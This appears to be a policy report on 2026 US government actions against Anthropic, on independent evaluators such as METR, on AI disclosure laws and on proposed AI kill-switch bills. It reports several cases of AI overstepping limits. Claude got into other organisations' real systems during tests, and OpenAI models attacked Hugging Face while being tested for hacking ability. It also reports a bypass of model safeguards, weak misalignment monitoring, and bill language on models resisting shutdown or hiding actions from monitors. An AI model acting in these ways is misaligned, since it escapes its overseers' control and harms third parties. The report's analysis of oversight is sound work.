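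Anthropic's own warnings about AI are now being used as evidence against it. In November the same think tank urged the appeals court not to reconsider the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier models, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. Those statements support caution about all frontier models, including models from the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

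### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

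Courts rarely grant such requests. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that this one will probably succeed, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also improve Anthropic's chances. As of late November, the full court had not announced a decision.

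The government had also appealed Lin's provisional order of March, but the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment bars the agencies it covers from carrying out Trump's order. The Section 4713 designation still stands, so government contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in their government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

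## Government restrictions on AI models based on undisclosed evidence

In two other disputes in 2026, the US government sought control over AI work but, unlike the Pentagon in the supply chain case, withheld its evidence from the public. Nobody has proved that the government misused a threat assessment in either case. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models for all users. In December, the press reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private data.

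### The June export order

Export controls restrict which goods and technology foreigners may receive. The Commerce Department usually publishes them as general rules, but it can send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under a related rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the June letter could cover Anthropic's foreign employees.

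Anthropic received the letter three days after it released the models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, demanded that the company get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to them anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

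Lutnick cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls his use of the second power odd, because he used a rule about particular countries to exclude nearly every foreigner and did not explain what military intelligence services would do with the models.

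It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but not the model itself. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Lawfare called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

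### What the government feared, and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick named a risk in his letter but gave no evidence for it. Further details came from Anthropic and the press. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only vetted partners could use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around part of Fable's safeguards. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that this finding convinced officials people would soon unlock the model's more dangerous abilities.

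Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. It called the vulnerabilities in the demonstration minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them. Anthropic later published the results of its own tests, in which weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of them, and all the models Anthropic tested, at least eight, could do the same.

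Anthropic had a strong interest in calling the problem minor because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion. But CyberScoop also found that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. If a Chinese model could already do this work, keeping Fable from Chinese spies would not have stopped them from doing it.

The tests showed only what this bypass produced, so an official could reasonably accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry that someone who had got past one safeguard would get past others. This worry does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The vetted partners already had that model with fewer safeguards, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards did not make their access more dangerous.

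### Protests from security experts and Congress

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which nearly 150 security leaders signed in protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They agreed that AI was making it much easier to find and attack software flaws, and that Anthropic's models were good at both. But they wrote that the models were "not uniquely good", and that taking them from defenders was dangerous when Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks openly in future. They said any regulation of models should use scientific tests and a democratic rule-making process, and give companies time to fix problems.

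Many of the signatories run or work for security companies, which have commercial reasons to want the best models. They were also well qualified to judge how unusual the abilities were. But they could describe Amazon's research only as they understood it, and they had no government analysis to examine.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for that analysis on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) contains their twelve questions. The members wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order and know who had prepared them. They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether it had let Anthropic fix the problem first. They also asked what would have to happen before the department lifted the order.

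### How the order ended

Officials and Anthropic's staff negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. The State of AI reported that he kept the right to change the list of organisations and to bring back the licence requirement. The same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

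Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says this blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

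- to give it early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that it can test them before release
- to tell it quickly about serious bypasses and misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of a bypass. The first criterion is how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do. By Anthropic's own tests, the bypass that led to the order would score low on this criterion. The industry had no agreed scale in June, so neither side could appeal to a shared standard.

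The Commerce Department has not published a reasoned finding. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but did not explain what it had analysed. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office still described the reason for the order as an "undisclosed national security concern". No court examined the evidence. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once the models were available again.

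The government kept reviewing new models under a framework that it had also not published. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that a White House official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies made their own release decisions. That account is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's word "approve", or with the threat of criminal penalties in his letter.

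### The request to pause cryptography research

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. This was a request, unlike the export order, and there was no known penalty for refusing.

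Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) summarises a later Axios report. The companies had not broken commonly used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

The two companies answered on 5 December in a joint statement published by OpenAI. They confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause, and AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean the companies' tests were continuing.

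HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid". His view makes it unlikely that the companies or the NSA made up the problem. He is not a fully independent witness, however, because his centre is part of GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA and also breaks codes.

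In their statement, the companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. She had argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause prevents people from stealing new results from American companies, but it does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness.

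The value of a pause therefore depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal the method or find it alone. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of stealing the method, and a pause would remove that risk entirely. If the rival also has a 10% chance each month of finding the method alone, a pause lowers its chance of having it within a year from about 85% to 72%. If the chance of finding it alone is only 1% a month, a pause lowers the chance of having it within a year from about 52% to 11%. Goldwasser's argument is strong in the first case and weak in the second. The pause would also delay defenders, who learn from the same research which codes to replace first.

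### The NSA's mixed interest

The NSA breaks foreign codes and also protects the American government's communications. If it alone knows of a weakness in a widely used code, it can read other people's messages until somebody fixes it. Disclosing the weakness would make Americans safer, but also the people the NSA spies on. Its advice on what cryptographers should study or publish may therefore serve either purpose.

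The NSA has misled the public about the security of encryption before. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had created a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and got it into a US government standard. Programs use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied trying to weaken its products. The government stopped recommending the generator in 2014.

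Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who tried in 2015 to limit the NSA's influence on such standards, wrote on 5 December that AI would inevitably discover the agency's secret backdoors. But the companies described the new weaknesses as part of the underlying mathematics, which would mean that nobody planted them. The NSA also urged people to replace the codes quickly, which is evidence that it was not trying to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible. It could still want to decide who learns the details, and to learn of the next discovery before anyone else.

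### What would distinguish good faith from self-interest

On a good-faith reading of the June order, officials saw a possible route to dangerous abilities, stopped access first and planned to judge the technical merits later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive. On a self-serving reading, the administration used a minor flaw to punish a company it was already fighting over the Pentagon's contract, or to gain influence over future models. The December request could likewise be an attempt to buy time for repairs or to control research that the NSA finds useful. Each reading predicts different contents for documents that remain secret:

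| Missing document | If officials acted in good faith | If they were serving their own interests |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's risk assessment | Dated before 12 June, with technical reasons for covering both models | Written after the order, or never written |
| Its tests of other companies' models | The same test for all, with similar action against any that failed | No tests, or failures that it ignored |
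| Its conditions for lifting the order | Set early and limited to the security problem | Changed during the talks to include unrelated concessions |
| The NSA's request | Limited to dangerous findings, with a date for review | Open-ended, and broad enough to stop defensive research |
| The NSA's decisions about what to disclose | It told those who could repair the weaknesses | It kept some weaknesses for spying |

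The public evidence on the June order is mixed. The government also limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that it was only punishing Anthropic, and it lifted the order soon after Anthropic had dealt with the bypass. But OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, even though, according to Anthropic, it could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's commitments also went well beyond fixing the bypass, though the company says they partly continued work it was already doing with the government.

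*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. If the officials asked before 12 June and explained why, the order looks less abrupt than Anthropic's account suggests.

### When publishing the evidence would do harm

The government can't publish all its evidence. Instructions for getting around a safeguard would help people do so, and even naming a weak code would show attackers where to look.

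In cryptography, the most convincing evidence may be the attack itself. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that an attack that fully breaks a code is easy to verify, because its discoverer can hand over the program and anyone can check that it recovers secret keys. A method that only makes an attack faster is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right thing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the company could publish two such findings in July because neither affected any system in use. The December findings did affect systems in use.

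An outsider could partly solve this problem by creating a new key and challenging the companies to recover it. Recovering it would prove, without revealing their method, that they can break the code. But the test works only if the attack is practical to run, and the companies reportedly still lacked the computing power. The test would also reveal which code was weak.

How long the evidence must stay secret depends on how long the repair takes. Anthropic had blocked the reported bypass by the end of June, so Commerce could then have explained its decision with little risk. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably finish later. An enemy can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it has the method, even if the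 cryptography has since been replaced. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger in December's dispute than in June's.

Much of the undisclosed information would be safe to publish, however. Commerce could, without helping hackers, publish the date of its assessment, its legal reasoning, a list of the other models it tested and its conditions for lifting the order. The NSA could publish the scope of its request and say when the pause would end. The four House members had offered to hear anything more sensitive in a classified meeting.

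## Independent review of AI companies' risk assessments

The Commerce Department never published its reasons for the June export order, but outsiders can now examine much of the evidence behind AI companies' own risk assessments. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators. California and the European Union also require companies to disclose what they know about the dangers of their models. The people who designed these checks were mostly thinking of companies that understate dangers, and the checks are weaker against exaggeration, which is what David Sacks accused Anthropic of.

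### Who checks the companies

The evaluator with the deepest access is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives METR this access because it can't publish some of the evidence about a model's risks without helping attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read that evidence and publish their conclusions.

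Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval. METR is at the third level, with access much like an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The British and American governments also have institutes that test models.

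| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk teams, but see no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Inside the company, within an agreed scope | Models, often before release, under voluntary agreements | Models, often before release, under voluntary agreements |
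| Funding | Donations. METR takes no fee, but companies give it free use of their models | METR takes no fee. Goodfire is a commercial company | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |
| Choice of questions | METR covers risks, incidents and the company's practices | Agreed with OpenAI | The institute, mainly on security | The government, mainly on national security and foreign models |
| Right to publish | Yes, without approval | Yes | Publishes some results | Publishes some results |
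| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Terms mostly unpublished | Terms mostly unpublished |

METR won the right to publish only with difficulty. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could say, because they feared exposing trade secrets. The government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they need their cooperation and answer to ministers. The American institute is part of the department that issued the June export order, so it would find it hard to announce that the order had no technical basis.

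Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratory they evaluate. By that standard, Accenture is not an independent reviewer.

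### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers from its models up to mid-July. One part considers whether a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging research inside the company. The report argues that the models probably can't do much harm unnoticed, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little damage, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

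Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the private version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The review predates METR's deeper access, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions at its request.

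The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because this reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

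The private version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, without any way of knowing it. METR couldn't describe the examples, but it could tell readers that they made the monitoring look weaker. Ennis and Burling tried to give the Supreme Court a similar warning in 1944, but the War Department had it cut from their brief.

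A second review dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the company's central estimate was only slightly under two. The company thought the true figure was probably lower but might be above two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, as the CIA's public paper on Iraq had done. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

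METR had been harsher about the previous report, concluding in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems. Staff noticed only in August, while collecting material for METR, that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

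### What the disclosure laws require

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

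| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model with a summary of the risk assessment | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk. The full versions go to the EU's AI Office |
| May withhold | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The company must describe and justify what it cut, and keep the full text for five years | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
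| Audits | None required, but companies must state how far they used outside evaluators | None required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions. The AI Office can also test models itself |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks, and requires an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own, but general labour law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate. EU whistleblower law also covers breaches of the AI Act |
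| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The Commission has been able to fine companies under the Act since August 2026 |

The two state laws may not last in their current form. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. The draft is hard to reconcile with his November essay, in which he wanted states to stay free to go further in most areas.

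SB 53's whistleblower protections cover safety employees who go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but not those who go to outside evaluators or journalists. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. But Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Whatever their contracts allow, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

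David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time. He then said publicly that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" (quoted in thezvi, *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

### Whether the same rules catch exaggeration

One clause of the California law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The clause covers deliberate exaggeration as well as concealment, but a breach would be hard to prove if the company had written only that something "could" happen. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company whose warning has helped it win customers or keep out rivals.

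The rest of the system favours caution. If a company reports a high risk, regulators expect stronger safeguards and have little reason to ask whether the risk is that high. The whistleblower clause protects an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. An employee who believes the company has invented a danger has no danger to report, so to be protected they would have to argue that the public warning was illegal.

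METR has mostly reviewed whether a reassuring conclusion was justified. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence in its August report could still plausibly support "very low", the rating it had just abandoned, so METR could have reviewed whether the new rating was too high. Such a review would use the same methods, but somebody has to commission it.

### An invented case: a model too dangerous to sell

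Suppose a company called Larkfield announces in May that its new model can break into the control systems of water and power plants, and that it will share the model only with fifteen chosen partners. The only evidence it gives of this ability is that the model completed 28 of 40 simulated attacks.

A reviewer would first check whether Larkfield set its threshold before it knew the result. Its policy, published in January, was to withhold any model that completed more than half of these 40 attacks. The new model completed 70%, so the policy required Larkfield to withhold it. But the policy did not fix the number of attempts, and in May Larkfield gave the model 20 tries at each attack and counted an attack as completed if one try succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). The threshold therefore has to include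 the test conditions, and any later change needs a date and a reason. Real companies do change their thresholds. Anthropic changed two between its February and August reports, and thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it can rewrite the whole policy whenever it likes.

Next, the evaluator runs its own test with 60 attacks that Larkfield has never seen, so the company can't choose tasks that suit its model or train the model on them. Anthropic has warned that safety tests are easy to manipulate and that small design choices can change the result, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The evaluator also gives the same attacks, with the same 20 attempts, to the best model already on sale to the public.

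| Test | Larkfield's model | Best public model |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's 40 attacks | 28 (70%) | Not tested |
| Evaluator's 60 attacks | 39 (65%) | 36 (60%) |

Larkfield told the truth about its model, but a public model does almost as well, and with 60 tasks a gap of three could easily be luck. Keeping the new model from everyone except the partners would therefore prevent few attacks. Larkfield might still be right if the three extra attacks were the only ones to disable a plant's safety controls. The average would hide that difference, so the evaluator should publish the results by type of attack. Epoch AI made a comparison of this sort for Claude Mythos Preview, using public evidence.

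The reviewer would then ask for the results that Larkfield did not announce. Suppose Larkfield ran ten kinds of test and published only the one in which its model beat the older models. Even if the new model were no better, and each test had only a 5% chance of showing an improvement through luck, at least one of the ten would show one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Larkfield could prevent suspicion of selective reporting by giving the evaluator a list of the tests before running them and publishing every result.

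Evaluators also need the freedom to publish a finding of no unusual danger. An evaluator at Anthropic's lowest level of access could not publish such a finding without permission. That level currently includes SecureBio, the nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A company that wanted to seem dangerous could in principle suppress a reassuring finding as easily as one that wanted to seem safe could suppress an alarming one.

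The last thing to review is the company's commercial interests. Larkfield discloses that six of its fifteen partners are investors or major customers, that all of them pay twice the normal price, and that it turned away two security companies that compete with its own products. None of this proves bad faith, and the same document should also list the costs to the company. Amodei has argued that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by not releasing its Mythos-class models generally between February and June. He is defending his own company, but an evaluator with access to its sales forecasts from February could check whether it expected to lose money by waiting.

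Larkfield is a case of unsupported remedy. It did not lie about the danger, but the danger doesn't justify its choice of who gets the model. If the public model had completed only 10 of the 60 attacks, the case for a restriction would have been strong, and the main thing left to explain would have been why the two security companies were rejected.

METR's staff at Anthropic could probably carry out most of these checks today. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish how a supposedly dangerous model compares with its rivals' public models.

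### Dependence on the companies

Experts told Reuters that they doubted the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. METR does not need the companies' fees, as it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it could evaluate little without access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that companies give METR this access and let it use the models for free, for both its research and its evaluations.

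METR criticised Anthropic's report in May and still received much deeper access in October, which is the best evidence so far that reviewers can criticise a company without losing access. But this is a single case, in a year when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had reasons to look open. Anthropic's trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could also have requested an external review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi examined that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A legal right of access would be more reliable, because a company could not withdraw it after a bad review. A regulator could also assign the reviewers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

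Evaluators' dependence on companies and donors is a particular problem when a company exaggerates a danger. When a company plays down a danger, an evaluator may want to agree in order to stay on good terms with it, but has a reason to disagree because its donors presumably give money out of worry about AI. When a company exaggerates a danger, the evaluator has both reasons to agree. METR's finding that the models were not yet very capable shows that evaluators can resist these pressures, but a review of an alarming claim should still include someone with no stake in whether it is believed.

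### The shortage of people without ties

Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of those have worked with the companies or know people there. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes this point in hostile terms. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, who had been Dario Amodei's colleague at OpenAI and his housemate. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded two organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that some METR staff also have ties to. The article suggests that these connections could involve fraud and corruption, but gives no evidence of either. The connections are still a fair reason to want a second reviewer from a different circle, and METR should disclose them in its reports.

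The small number of reviewers is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He added that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but he is right that six people are too few to vouch for everything. They can test the claims that matter most and a random selection of the rest, so that staff can't predict what they will check. Under the EU code, a company may even go without outside evaluators if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. While experts are this scarce, that exception could apply so often that the requirement has little effect.

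Where neutral experts are lacking, people with opposing interests can partly replace them, as on the National Academy of Sciences' telephone panel in 1970. A panel for a model like Larkfield's might include a rival developer, an engineer from a water company and a researcher who publicly doubts such warnings. Companies will object to showing rivals their secrets, and giving more people access makes leaks more likely. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But a rival doesn't need to see inside the model to design the attacks, agree on the number of attempts or check the scoring, and Larkfield's claim depended on those three things.

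## Limits on government powers triggered by AI threat assessments

Outside evaluators can criticise a company's risk assessment, but only a government can order the company to switch off a model in response. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several laws that would let officials do this or would require companies to build in a shutdown switch themselves. None has passed. How easily officials could misuse the power depends largely on who would identify the danger, what evidence they would need and how long the power would last, and the proposals differ on all three.

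### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow, restrict or stop such a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself. The government would have no direct access to the company's servers (Anadolu, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*).

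Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. They also include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, even if no harm follows, so a model that hid a trivial mistake from its monitoring software would qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, but it could require the company to suspend users whom the secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An official could try to use that power to suspend critics.

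In other ways the trigger is narrow. Officials could act only after an incident, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's models carried out that attack during a test of their hacking ability. Lawyers could argue about whether it was still a test once the models had left the test environment. The idea for the bill probably came before the attack was public, since the text is dated 13 July and Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

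### Senator Kennedy's bill, the FRONTIER Act and the proposed ban

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to install a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). No official would have to find that a danger existed, so there would be no government finding to prove, publish or appeal. That removes one opportunity for misuse, but it leaves the decision to the company that would lose the most money from a shutdown.

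Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Paul as saying it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay.

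The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

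The most far-reaching proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale might meet that definition. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so its interpretation of those words could determine which models are destroyed.

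| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred outside testing | An imminent catastrophic risk | For the pause, the law itself. For the ban, superintelligence |
| Who makes the finding | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary | Congress for the pause, and the new agency for the ban |
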